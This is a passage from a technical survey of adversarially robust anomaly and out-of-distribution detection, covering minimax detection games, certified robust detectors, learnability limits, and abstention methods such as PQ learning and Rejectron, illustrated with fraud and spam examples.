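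Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. The claims could still be true, since such a classifier might exist but be too slow to run. A more ordinary explanation is that the detectors' developers tested them against weak attacks.

The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at distance e/2 can be turned into a slow detector. The detector checks whether the classifier gives the same label to every image within e/2 of the input. If so, it outputs that label, and otherwise it raises an alarm. Suppose a manipulated image is within e of the original image x. The image halfway between them is within e/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If all the labels around the manipulated image agree, they must therefore be correct. With unlimited computing time,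 detection is easier than classification only because it allows twice the distance.

The reduction applies to claims about every possible change within a given distance. A claim to detect only a named list of attacks doesn't imply a robust classifier. The argument also doesn't apply directly to batch tests, because the search needs a decision on each image. Zhou and colleagues cite the difficulty of judging single images as a reason for testing batches.

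### What a sound test reports

A test result means little unless the report states the attack set. For a fraud detector, the set might be all payments up to 1,000 euros from at most five stolen cards, and for an image detector, all changes that alter each colour value by at most 4. Miller and colleagues also want researchers to state what the attacker and the defender each know, so that readers can check whether a defence relies on hidden information about the attack.

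At least some of the test attackers should know the detector, including its threshold, and have time to adapt to it. A successful attack proves that the detector can be evaded, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it can't. If 20 independent attempts with one method all fail, that method could still succeed up to about 14% of the time (at 95% confidence), and another method might succeed every time. The test report should therefore describe how hard the attackers tried, including which methods they used and how long they worked.

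A detector should be trained on data from before a certain date and tested on data from after it, so that the test doesn't hide any decline in performance over time. But the later attacks were responses to whatever detector was in use then, so this test can't replace one with attackers who know about the detector being tested.

An evaluation should report results separately for each type of attack, along with the number of examples. A bank with a different mix of frauds can then calculate its own average at the same threshold. Results for rare types need particular care, because a detector that catches all 20 examples of a type could still plausibly miss up to 14% of attacks of that type.

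Finally, the report should state what the attacker has to do, risk or give up to evade the detector. This can include the number of probes, the number of alarms along the way and any reduction in what the attack achieves. A miss rate alone wouldn't show that the more detailed version of PAYL, the traffic detector, forced attackers to make their attacks longer, or that the threshold in the theft example makes informed attackers steal less.

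## Detection as a game between detector and attacker

Testing a detector against informed attackers shows how badly that detector can do. Finding the detector with the best worst-case result is a separate problem, and game theorists call its solution minimax. El-Yaniv and Nisenson worked out the minimax detector for a defender who knows P exactly, so every miss in their game comes from the attacker's choices rather than a shortage of data.

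In the basic game, each input is one of N events, and event i has probability p_i under P. The defender moves first and picks a rejection function r, which raises an alarm on event i with probability r(i). The false-alarm rate, which is the sum of p_i·r(i) over all events, may not exceed delta. The attacker, who knows P and r, then picks Q from the attack set to minimize the detection rate, which is the sum of q_i·r(i), where q_i is the probability of event i under Q.

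A deterministic detector, such as one with a fixed threshold, sets each r(i) to either 0 or 1. A randomised detector can also use values in between. If r(i) is 0.3, the detector raises an alarm at a random 30% of the occurrences of event i. The attacker may know this rate but not which occurrences will trigger an alarm.

### An attacker with no restrictions

If the attacker can use any Q, the best attack is to send the event with the lowest r(i) every time. A deterministic detector never raises an alarm at that event, so it misses every attack.

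Randomising helps a little. The false-alarm rate is the average of r(i) weighted by P, and the lowest r(i) can't be higher than that average, so the detection rate against this attacker can't be higher than delta. To reach delta, the detector has to use the same r(i) for every event that nominal data can produce. This amounts to ignoring the input and raising an alarm with probability delta, which misses 95% of attacks when delta is 5%.

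The coin's one merit is that it has a slightly better than even chance of catching a thief at least once in 14 attempts, whereas a thief who finds a gap in a deterministic detector can use it forever. El-Yaniv and Nisenson still consider the result practically worthless, and conclude that the game is interesting only if something restricts the attacker. Hiding P or r from the attacker doesn't improve the guarantee, because a worst-case guarantee must hold even if the attacker guesses correctly.

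### When alarms belong at low density

Most detectors are deterministic and flag the rarest events. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that no deterministic rule has a better worst case, provided the attack set has two properties.

Property A concerns two events, j and k, where j is rarer than k under P. If the attacker can use a distribution Q with q_j < q_k, the property requires that the attacker can also use one that matches Q on every event except j and k and gives k a probability of at most q_j. Property C requires that the attacker can swap the probabilities of any two events that are equally common under P.

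Suppose a rule raises an alarm at k but not at the rarer event j. Moving the alarm to j lowers the false-alarm rate and, given Property A, can't lower the guaranteed detection rate. Against any attack Q, the move replaces q_k with q_j in the detection rate. If q_k is no larger than q_j, the old rule did no better against Q. If q_k is larger, then by Property A there is another attack against which the old rule does no better than the new rule does against Q. Repeating the move shifts all the alarms towards the rarest events. Property C covers the case where delta allows alarms at only some of a group of equally rare events.

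The result can fail without Property A. For example, suppose three events have probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, and delta is 0.1. A deterministic detector can raise an alarm at the first event or the second without exceeding delta, but not at both. If the only possible attack is Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97), an alarm at the rarest event catches 1% of attacks, while an alarm at the second catches 2%. Mimicry attackers, who copy the most common behaviour of legitimate users, may have an attack set of this kind.

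Even when both properties hold, a worst-case optimal rule may detect no attacks. An unrestricted attacker's set has both properties, so the low-density rule is optimal against that attacker, but only because every deterministic rule misses 100% of the attacks.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson also prove a version for continuous data. It replaces Property A with the condition that, when two regions have equal nominal probability but different volumes, an attacker who can favour the smaller region can also favour the larger one instead. Volume depends on the coordinates, so an attack set can meet the condition when payments are measured in euros and fail it when they are converted to logarithms. The game gives a better reason for low-density alarms than the premise that anomalies are uniform, but it still depends on the choice of scale.

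### An attacker who has to differ from normal users

A natural restriction is that Q must differ from P by some minimum amount. El-Yaniv and Nisenson measure the difference mainly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q||P) = q_1·log2(q_1/p_1) + … + q_N·log2(q_N/p_N),

and require it to be at least L. Each logarithm counts how many doublings separate the event's probability under P from its probability under Q, and the divergence averages this count over the attacks. It is zero when Q equals P. The restriction suits an attacker who can't observe legitimate users closely enough to copy them.

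Measuring the divergence in the other direction wouldn't restrict the attacker. D(P||Q) becomes very large if Q gives almost no probability to an event that occurs in nominal data. An attacker could meet any required minimum by nearly avoiding one such event and otherwise attacking as before.

Suppose that 10% of a bank's payments are made at night and 90% by day, so that P = (0.1, 0.9), and that the false-alarm limit delta is 5%. If thieves must differ from customers by at least 1 bit, they have to make about 58% of their payments at night. A deterministic rule can't raise an alarm at every night payment, because its false-alarm rate would be 10%, so it raises no alarms and misses every theft. A randomised rule can raise an alarm at half of the night payments, which is r = (0.5, 0). Its false-alarm rate is then 5%, and it catches half of the 58%, so it misses about 71% of thefts.

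| Required divergence, in bits | Least share of thefts at night | Thefts missed, deterministic rule | Thefts missed, best randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or less | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 100% | 79% |
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 71% |
| 2 | 81% | 100% | 60% |
| 3.32 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, the requirement is so weak that thieves can make all their payments by day, and the best the bank can do is toss the coin.

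El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that, even with more than two possible events, the best attack uses at most two of them, unless the attacker can put everything on one of the events where alarms are least likely. In that case the coin is the best defence. Otherwise, one of the two is a common event with few alarms, where the attacker would prefer to put everything. The other is a rare event, which the attacker sends just often enough to reach the required divergence. Spreading the attacks more widely tends to lower the divergence, so it doesn't help the attacker. This worst-case attack is very different from the uniform distribution that a density threshold assumes.

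The two-event result also lets the defender compute the best r with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The program maximises the detection rate z that the defender can guarantee. It requires that the false-alarm rate equal delta, that a more common event never have a higher alarm probability than a rarer one, and that every candidate attack have a detection rate of at least z. With 50 events, there are at most 625 candidate attacks.

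El-Yaniv and Nisenson ran simulations with 50 events and delta at 5%, varying the required divergence up to 12.5 bits. At each value, they generated 50 arbitrary nominal distributions and 50 normal distributions divided into bins, and computed the best deterministic and randomised rules for each. Both kinds of rule were ineffective when the required divergence was small. At higher values the randomised rule missed significantly fewer attacks, until the requirement became so strict that the difference disappeared. By then, the attacker presumably has to rely on events so rare that a deterministic rule can flag all of them without its false-alarm rate exceeding delta.

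Restricting the attacker doesn't always help the defender. In one example, 16 events have probability 0.05 each and one has probability 0.2. When L is 3 bits, the linear program still returns the coin, apparently for any delta between 0.001 and 0.999.

The reason is that the rare events are common as a group. The best attack sends one of the 16 rare events about 75% of the time and the more common event otherwise. The attacker moves second and can pick whichever of the 16 has the fewest alarms, so the defender has to treat them alike. Raising the alarm probability of all 16 by one percentage point adds 0.8 points of false alarms and catches only 0.75 points of attacks, while the coin catches one point of attacks for each point of false alarms. Adding alarms on the more common event doesn't help either, because the attacker would then avoid it. The added false alarms and the added catches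 become equal at 3.2 bits, where the attacker has to send the rare event 80% of the time, and the defender does better than the coin only above that. Much real data resembles this example. Almost any individual photograph is extremely improbable, yet such photographs make up nearly all the nominal data.

### Attackers with something to gain

A minimum divergence limits how closely attacks can resemble nominal data but doesn't account for what they achieve. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) added the players' utilities to the game. A spammer loses utility with each change to a message and gains utility if the message gets past the filter. The filter's designer works out in advance which changes would be worthwhile for the spammer.

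*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) combines payoffs with a strict limit on false alarms. The attacker receives the reward R(x) for an attack x only if the detector raises no alarm, so the expected gain is (1 − r(x))·R(x), where r(x) is the probability of an alarm. The defender first commits to an r chosen to minimize the attacker's maximum expected gain, and the attacker then chooses the x with the highest expected gain.

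If the defender observes each attack exactly, the solution is a formula. To hold the attacker's expected gain to V or less at every x, the defender needs

r(x) = max(0, 1 − V/R(x)).

A lower V requires more alarms, so a computer can use bisection to find the V at which the false-alarm rate equals delta.

The detector raises alarms according to how much damage an input could do. The density of x doesn't appear in the formula, and P matters only for finding V. If an attacker would gain less than V from an input, the detector never raises an alarm for it, however improbable the input is.

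In the earlier theft example, nominal data follow a standard normal distribution and R(x) is the amount x. With delta at 1%, the best deterministic rule raises an alarm above 2.33, and an informed thief takes just under that. The formula gives V = 1.61 for the same false-alarm rate. The randomised rule raises an alarm at 20% of payments of 2 and 68% of payments of 5, so a thief who takes any amount above 1.61 earns 1.61 on average, about 31% less than an informed thief gains under the deterministic rule.

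The defender often can't observe the attack exactly. Petrova and colleagues give the example of an intruder who wants to copy a 100 MB file from a computer through its owner's Dropbox folder. The detector receives only the total uploaded each hour, which combines the intruder's data with the owner's. It can't calculate R(x) from that total, so the formula no longer applies.

One alternative is to divide the feature space into a grid and solve a linear program. The grid grows exponentially with the number of features, so Petrova and colleagues could use 1,000 steps for a single feature but only four steps per feature for five features. With ten features, the program didn't finish within 24 hours.

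The other method, based on an algorithm called exploitability descent, trains a neural network to output r(x). In each round, the algorithm searches for the most profitable attack on the current network, then adjusts the network to raise more alarms at that attack. It also penalizes false alarms, and the penalty grows while the false-alarm rate is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. After training, the defender picks two networks from different rounds and chooses between them at random for each input, with odds that keep the average false-alarm rate within the limit.

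Petrova and colleagues first used artificial data for which they could compute the best possible rule. With 20 features, the attacker gained on average 6.5% more against the network than against the best rule. With five features, the linear program was already more than 15% worse than the best rule.

The next experiment used 20,000 real queries to the Domain Name System, which converts web addresses into numerical ones. Malware can smuggle data out of a network by encoding them in the addresses it looks up. The detectors measured three features of the queries in each 20-second interval. The attacker's reward was the total length of the queries multiplied by their total entropy, a rough measure of how much data they could carry. The false-alarm limit was 5%. The table shows the attack with the highest reward against each detector.

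| Detector | Attacker's expected gain | Reward if the attack raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability descent | 58.75 | 146.69 |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 |
| Isolation Forest | 86.74 | 217.94 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 |

The attacker gained 46% more against the best ordinary detector than against the one trained for the game. The trained detector also led the attacker to choose attacks with smaller rewards. However, its training used the same reward function as the test, which gave it an advantage. The researchers estimated the best attack by sampling 30,000 candidates. Repeating the sampling 10,000 times gave estimates between 58.37 and 58.75, so the method is consistent, but a better search might still find an attack with a larger reward.

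### Networks trained against the worst nearby input

Research on image classifiers uses a different attack set. In out-of-distribution detection, the detector tries to reject images that belong to none of the classifier's categories. The attacker starts with such an image and may change each colour value slightly to make the detector accept it. The attacker can choose any change within this limit, but the starting images come from a fixed dataset, so these experiments still assume a distribution for the starting images.

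A simple detector raises an alarm when a classifier has low confidence in its label. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained classifiers whose confidence provably stays low on every image within a given distance of an out-of-distribution image.

They used interval bound propagation, which bounds the value of each unit in the network under the permitted changes. For example, if a unit computes 2a − 3b, and the changes leave a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. Passing such intervals through every layer gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for any change the attacker makes within the permitted distance. Training then lowers this limit for foreign images while the classifier learns its usual task.

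The next table shows AUCs in per cent for five ways of training. In the first experiment, the nominal images are house numbers from SVHN and the foreign ones are photographs from CIFAR-10. The attacker can change each colour value by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the second, the nominal images are from CIFAR-10 and the foreign ones are from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other categories, and the limit is about 3. Each cell gives the AUC without an attack, the AUC under the strongest attack the researchers found, and the AUC that the intervals guarantee.

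| Training | House numbers against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 / 11.1 / 0 | 84.3 / 13.0 / 0 |
| With foreign images | 100 / 62.5 / 0 | 92.4 / 11.0 / 0 |
| With attacked foreign images | 100 / 99.5 / 0 | 90.7 / 74.5 / 0 |
| With intervals for the easiest 80% | 100 / 95.3 / 91.3 | 85.6 / 48.2 / 42.3 |
| With intervals for all foreign images | 99.7 / 98.4 / 98.1 | 70.0 / 54.7 / 54.2 |

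An AUC below 50 means the detector typically scores attacked images as more normal than real nominal images. Interval training solves the first problem almost completely. On the second, applying the intervals to every foreign image lowers the AUC without an attack from 92.4 to 70.0. Bitterwolf and colleagues suspect this happened because their 50 million foreign training images included some from CIFAR-10's categories, so the network had to become less confident about nominal images too.

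Adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked images, gives the best AUC under attack on CIFAR-10, but that figure may be too high. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that attacks often get stuck where the network's output is flat, and that some networks looked robust until the researchers tried attacks built on other networks. The guaranteed AUC doesn't depend on the quality of an attack, but it does depend on the foreign images. A classifier of handwritten digits had a guaranteed AUC of 78.0 against pictures of clothing but only 3.3 against handwritten letters.

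The guarantee had little effect on classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network with intervals for 80% of the foreign images labelled 90.1% of nominal images correctly, the same as the ordinary network. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes another method with guarantees for foreign images, designed to preserve performance on nominal images. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that provides certificates for any network without retraining it.

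The 2021 method doesn't cover manipulated nominal images, which an attacker could use to cause false alarms. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on nominal images and attacks on foreign images both impair detection. It proposes a form of adversarial training that smooths the network's training loss.

Recent detectors without adversarial training still fail badly under attack. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested detectors that learn a single category of CIFAR-10 and treat the others as anomalies. Under a standard set of attacks, seven ordinary detectors had AUCs between 0.7% and 16.6%, and three trained for robustness had AUCs between 2.0% and 29.6%. *RODEO* (2025) describes an adversarially trained detector that does much better on the same dataset. Its AUC is 87.4%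 without an attack and 69.3% under similar attacks, where results for individual categories range from 53.6% to 80.0%.

Detectors built on large pretrained vision models are still vulnerable to attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that an attack lowered the AUC of industrial defect detectors from over 75% to between 21% and 34%. With four example images, the proposed defence raised the AUC under attack to 76.2%, 61.8% and 59.4% on three datasets, and lowered it by at most about three percentage points without an attack.

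Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, defend existing detectors without retraining them. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, scores each copy and takes the median. If the median already looks normal, ROSS adds a bonus, which is larger when the 25 scores agree closely. They found that scores for out-of-distribution images tend to vary more under noise.

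The ROSS results can be compared directly with the coin, which misses 95% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When attackers could change each colour value of a foreign image by up to 8, four ordinary detectors on CIFAR-10 missed between 99.6% and 99.99% of attacks, which is worse than the coin, even though the coin ignores the image. With ROSS, the same four missed between 82% and 94%, a small improvement on the coin for detectors that use the image.

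The protection also worsens detection when there is no attack. With very little noise, one version of ROSS had an AUC of 91% without an attack and 19% under the strongest attack. At the recommended noise level, these figures were 85% and 54%, and with even more noise they were 59% and 50%.

Most of the attacks targeted the underlying detector and ignored the noise. In a smaller experiment, Stoica and colleagues aimed an attack at ROSS itself, and it was less successful. They explain that noise makes the attacker's calculations less precise. But an attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the simpler attack, so that attacker's best option must be at least as strong. This suggests that their search didn't find the best attack, and the true miss rates may be higher.

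### What the defender has to guess

All these guarantees depend on the attack set, which the defender usually has to guess. Suppose the bank assumes that thieves differ from its customers by 1 bit and flags half of the night payments. If thieves switch to attacking only by day, the rule catches none of them, while the coin would catch 5%. A wrong restriction on the attack set can therefore be worse than no restriction. Similarly, a certificate for small colour changes doesn't cover an attacker who can rotate the image or replace part of it.

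Density thresholds also rest on a tacit guess, but a game at least lets the defender vary the guess. The bank can compute the best rule for several values of L and check how badly each rule does if the true value is lower. It might then choose a more cautious rule that has a slightly worse guarantee at 1 bit but raises some alarms during the day.

A bank may not know an attacker's payoffs, but it knows roughly how much each fraudulent payment costs it. If it uses its own loss as R(x), the formula of Petrova and colleagues keeps its expected loss at or below V for every x, whatever the attacker's motives. As with a fixed threshold, this limit applies only to each attempt. R(x) also has to include indirect losses. A one-euro payment that tests a stolen card costs little by itself, and if R(x) counted only that euro, the formula would never flag the payment.

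Random alarms are hard to justify to the people they affect. If two customers make the same payment at the same time, the bank may block only one of them, purely by chance. One reply is that tax and customs officials already select some people at random. Another is that an alarm doesn't have to block anything. Petrova and colleagues treat r(x) as the probability that the defender inspects an event, and an inspection that the customer never notices needs less justification. Random alarms also cause no more false alarms across all customers than a deterministic rule with the same delta.

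Randomising works only if an alarm has consequences for the thief beyond stopping the payment. A thief who tries to take 5 in the earlier example has a 32% chance of success, so a thief who can keep trying needs about three attempts on average. The bank also has to make a fresh random choice for each payment. If it uses a fixed list of the kinds of payment that raise an alarm, thieves can learn by trial and error which kinds are not on it.

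The worst-case rule can also do much worse against attackers who haven't adapted. In the theft example, a fixed threshold of 2.33 catches almost all of the old attacks, while the randomised rule misses about a third. The table shows what each kind of thief earns per attempt at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Rule | Informed thieves | Thieves who use the old attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2.33 | 0.01 |
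| Randomised rule | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Either rule, with equal probability | 1.97 | 0.81 |

The last row uses Petrova and colleagues' theorem about mixtures. If a defender picks between two detectors at random for each input, the false-alarm rate is the weighted average of their rates, and an informed attacker's best gain is at most the weighted average of the two gains. The bank can therefore choose any compromise between the two rules without exceeding delta.

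If 10% of thieves know the threshold, the bank loses 0.24 per attempt with the fixed threshold, 0.93 with the equal mixture and 1.61 with the randomised rule. The randomised rule does better than the fixed threshold only when more than about 69% of thieves know the threshold. But thieves can tell one another the threshold, and if 80% of them learn it, the bank's loss with the fixed threshold rises to 1.86 per attempt. A bank can reasonably start with the fixed threshold if it audits enough accepted payments to notice when thefts start to cluster just below 2.33.

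## Abstaining when test inputs can be anything

A defender who does not guess the attack set must detect arbitrary anomalies, and no method can learn to do this from nominal data alone, however much data it has. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper.

With ordinary error counting, the risk of a detector is its expected share of mistakes,

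risk = (1 − a) · false-alarm rate + a · miss rate,

where a is again the fraction of anomalies. The learner receives n nominal points and picks a detector from a fixed collection. Detection is learnable over a set of combinations of P, Q and a if some method brings the expected risk within e(n) of the lowest risk in the collection. The margin e(n) must fall to zero as n grows, and it must be the same for every combination in the set.

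If the set contains every combination, detection isn't learnable whenever two detectors in the collection disagree. The proof uses the fact that the training data don't depend on a, so the detector the learner chooses has to be nearly optimal for every a at once. That detector must therefore have both a false-alarm rate and a miss rate close to the lowest in the collection.

Overlap between P and Q makes this impossible. Suppose that 20% of customers' payments and half of thieves' payments are for exactly 50 euros, and that no other amount appears in both groups. Flagging 50-euro payments adds 0.2(1 − a) to the risk, and accepting them adds 0.5a. If 10% of payments are thefts (a = 0.1), flagging adds 18 percentage points and accepting adds 5. If half are thefts (a = 0.5), flagging adds 10 and accepting adds 25. The learner sees the same customer payments in both cases, so whichever option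 it picks will, in one of them, add at least 13 percentage points more risk than the other option.

### When detection is learnable

Forbidding overlap isn't enough to make anomaly detection learnable. Fang and colleagues show this using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a collection of rules is, defined as the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "flag everything above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single point either way but can't flag the smaller of two points without also flagging the larger. A finite VC dimension guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable, but it doesn't guarantee this for anomaly detection, even without overlap. If each input can be flagged by some detector and some detectors accept infinitely many inputs, a finite VC dimension makes anomaly detection without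 overlap impossible to learn.

Suppose customers never pay between 300 and 301 euros and thieves always do. A sample of 1,000 customer payments has many gaps of that width, and nothing in the sample shows which one the thieves use. More data would fill the accidental gaps, but thieves might use a narrower one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection without overlap stays unlearnable even if the learner may use any detector and the amount of data it needs may depend on P and Q. They then add conditions until learning becomes possible:

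| Condition, besides no overlap | Learnable? | Does one sample size work for every P and Q? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Anomalies keep a minimum distance from the region of nominal data | Yes | Yes, if that region has a limited size |
| The density of P, or of Q, changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the nominal region has a limited size |
| The nominal region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
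| The nominal region is convex and P has a density | Yes | No |

If the minimum distance between anomalies and nominal data is known, the detector can accept any input within that distance of a training point and flag everything else. It never misses an anomaly, and its false-alarm rate falls to zero as the training points fill the nominal region. But most of the attackers in the earlier examples violate the distance condition, because they place their inputs as close to nominal data as they can. A thief who buys groceries at the cardholder's usual shop violates even the requirement that anomalies not overlap with nominal data.

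### Answering correctly instead of detecting

Often the operator doesn't need to recognise anomalies. A spam filter can handle a strange message safely by labelling it correctly or passing it to a person. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a goal called PQ learning.

A classification task has a true rule f, such as the rule that decides which messages are spam. The learner isn't given f, but it is given a class C of rules that contains f. It also receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled test inputs from Q, which can be any distribution. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs, uses h to classify the inputs in S, and abstains on the rest.

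PQ learning limits the abstention rate on nominal data, which is the probability that an input from P falls outside S. It also limits the probability that an input from Q falls inside S and h mislabels it. The abstention rate on Q has no fixed limit, because abstaining on every test input may be right if all of them are unfamiliar. But it can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event.

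Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − r, their algorithm abstains on at most a share e of nominal inputs and mislabels at most 2e of test inputs, where

e = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/r) / n

and d is the VC dimension of C. With n = 100,000 and r = 5%, e is about 3.2% when d is 1 and 9.9% when d is 10. Errors in ordinary classification shrink roughly like d/n, so these are much worse, but for some classes no learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor.

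A second version of the guarantee covers an adversary who knows the training data, f, h and the algorithm. The adversary looks at a batch of n fresh nominal inputs and replaces any number of them with anything. With d = 1 and the same n and r, the learner mislabels at most 1.9% of the resulting batch, and its S leaves out at most 1.9% of the original inputs.

Both versions require the learner to see the test inputs before it chooses S. Otherwise, an attacker who finds one input that h mislabels and S contains can keep sending it.

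### How Rejectron chooses what to answer

The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that fit the training data as well as h does but disagree with it on the test inputs.

1. Train a classifier h from C that makes no mistakes on the training data, and let S contain every possible input.
2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on all the training inputs, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs in S.
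3. If c and h disagree on at most a share e of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Each round removes more than a share e of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/e rounds. The errors stay within the limit because f is one of the candidates in step 2. If h mislabelled more than a share e of the test inputs in S, f would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

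Abstentions on nominal data are rare because S always contains every training input. Fresh nominal inputs come from the same distribution, and a few classifiers from C are enough to describe S, so S is unlikely to contain all the training inputs but exclude many fresh ones. A smaller e reduces errors but increases abstentions, because it allows more rounds, which makes S more complicated and weakens this argument.

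Suppose a message is spam if it has at least θ links, for some unknown θ, and C contains every rule of this form. Legitimate messages in the training data have at most 4 links and spam messages have at least 10. Training happens to give h a cut-off of 10. Spammers discover that h accepts messages with 7 links. Of the next 100 messages, 60 have at most 4 links, 10 have at least 10, and 30 have exactly 7.

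A cut-off of 7 also fits the training data, and it disagrees with h on 30 of the 100 messages. If e is 5%, Rejectron removes messages with 7, 8 or 9 links from S. No rule that fits the training data disagrees with h on the other 70, so Rejectron stops, labels those 70 correctly and abstains on the 30 it removed. If only 3 of the 100 messages had 7 links, Rejectron would stop immediately and label all three legitimate, because 3% is within the permitted error.

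A message with 500 links is very unlike the training data, so a density threshold would flag it. Rejectron labels it spam rather than abstaining, because every rule in C that fits the training data labels it spam. This decision relies entirely on C, so if messages with more than 100 links were legitimate newsletters, Rejectron would mislabel them and never abstain.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified, one-round version on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker found one misclassified example and added 3,000 barely altered copies of it to the test set. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that can abstain but is trained without the test inputs, mislabelled 77% of the test inputs it classified. The simplified method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstained on whatever looked like a test input. At a suitable threshold,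 the method made few errors and seldom abstained on nominal letters. But thousands of near-copies are easy to spot, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the method handles more varied attacks.

The 2026 paper *Learning When to Stop* extends Rejectron to programs that imitate an expert and then act in an environment that responds differently from the expert's.

### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

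Rejectron doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues because it doesn't detect anomalies. If Q equals P, anomalies look exactly like nominal data, and no detector can separate the two better than chance. But a PQ learner then has an ordinary classification problem and can answer nearly every input correctly.

An operator could treat abstentions as alarms. The false-alarm rate would be at most e, but the miss rate would have no guaranteed limit, because an anomaly raises no alarm when the classifiers agree on its label. No detector can guarantee better than a coin toss against an unrestricted attacker, but that attacker gains less against Rejectron, because an answer helps the attacker only if it is wrong.

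The PQ learner is also given a class that contains the true rule and a sample of unlabelled test inputs, neither of which the detector in the theorem has. It couldn't have inferred from nominal data alone that spammers had moved to 7 links.

### Testing the whole batch first

Step 2 of Rejectron needs a method that finds the best-fitting classifier in C, and this search can take a very long time. Researchers believe that PQ learning that must work for every P takes more than polynomial time, even for simple rules such as "has a link and an attachment but no greeting".

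In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) get faster algorithms by letting the learner reject a whole test set instead of single inputs. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have error at most e on the test distribution. If the test inputs come from the training distribution, the learner must accept. Both guarantees hold with high probability for any test distribution, but the algorithms assume a particular kind of training distribution.

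One of their methods tests directly whether a shift could do harm. It uses the training data to narrow down the candidates for the true rule, then counts the test inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree. In the spam example, it would reject the batch in which 30% of messages have 7 links and accept a batch in which every message has 500 links.

When this method needs too much data, the learner can instead compare the moments of the training and test inputs, which are averages of the features, of their squares and products, and so on up to some degree k. If the moments are close, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works for rules that low-degree polynomials can approximate closely from above and below.

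The running times depend heavily on the class. In the table, m is the number of features, and each O hides a constant.

| True rule | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One side of a plane through the origin, with some wrong labels | Normal, or similarly well behaved | Polynomial in m/e |
| One side of any plane | Normal | m^O(log(1/e)) |
| One side of any plane, with some wrong labels | Normal, or uniformly random bits | About m^O(1/e²) |
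| Decision tree of size s, with some wrong labels | Uniformly random bits | m^O(log(s/e)) |

With 100 features and an e of 10%, and ignoring constants, the second row comes to about 40,000 steps and the third to 10^200. Some classes are harder still, such as convex regions, for which any such learner needs time exponential in m, while ordinary learning needs time exponential only in roughly the square root of m.

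Rejecting a whole batch also makes sabotage easy. One message with 500 links in a batch of 1,000 adds 250 to the average squared number of links, so a learner that compares moments may abstain on the other 999 messages too.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that rejecting batches and abstaining on single inputs (PQ learning) are equivalent problems if learners must succeed for every training distribution. It is not known whether they are also equivalent for a fixed training distribution. For some simple logical circuits with uniformly random inputs, there is a fast method for rejecting batches, but nobody knows a fast PQ learner.

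### Predicting one input at a time

Most spam filters can't wait to collect a batch of messages before classifying them. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a stream of T inputs. In each round, an adversary either inserts any input it chooses or lets one be drawn from P. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the true label. It never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. A wrong prediction counts as an error in every round, but an abstention counts only if the input was drawn from P.

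*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) points out that this is an online version of PQ learning without the clean training set, because the adversary may have supplied any of the past inputs. The labels are still true, however, which is enough for the learner to avoid all mistakes when the rule is a threshold on a continuous scale. It abstains only when an input falls in the gap between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, and inserted inputs can only narrow that gap.

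A nominal input lands in the gap only if it is closer to the true threshold than every earlier nominal input on its side. Because nominal inputs are independent draws, the chance of this for the n-th one is at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, the expected number of abstentions on nominal inputs is therefore at most about 29. If the learner had to answer every time, the adversary could keep choosing inputs inside the gap and cause mistakes in a constant share of the rounds.

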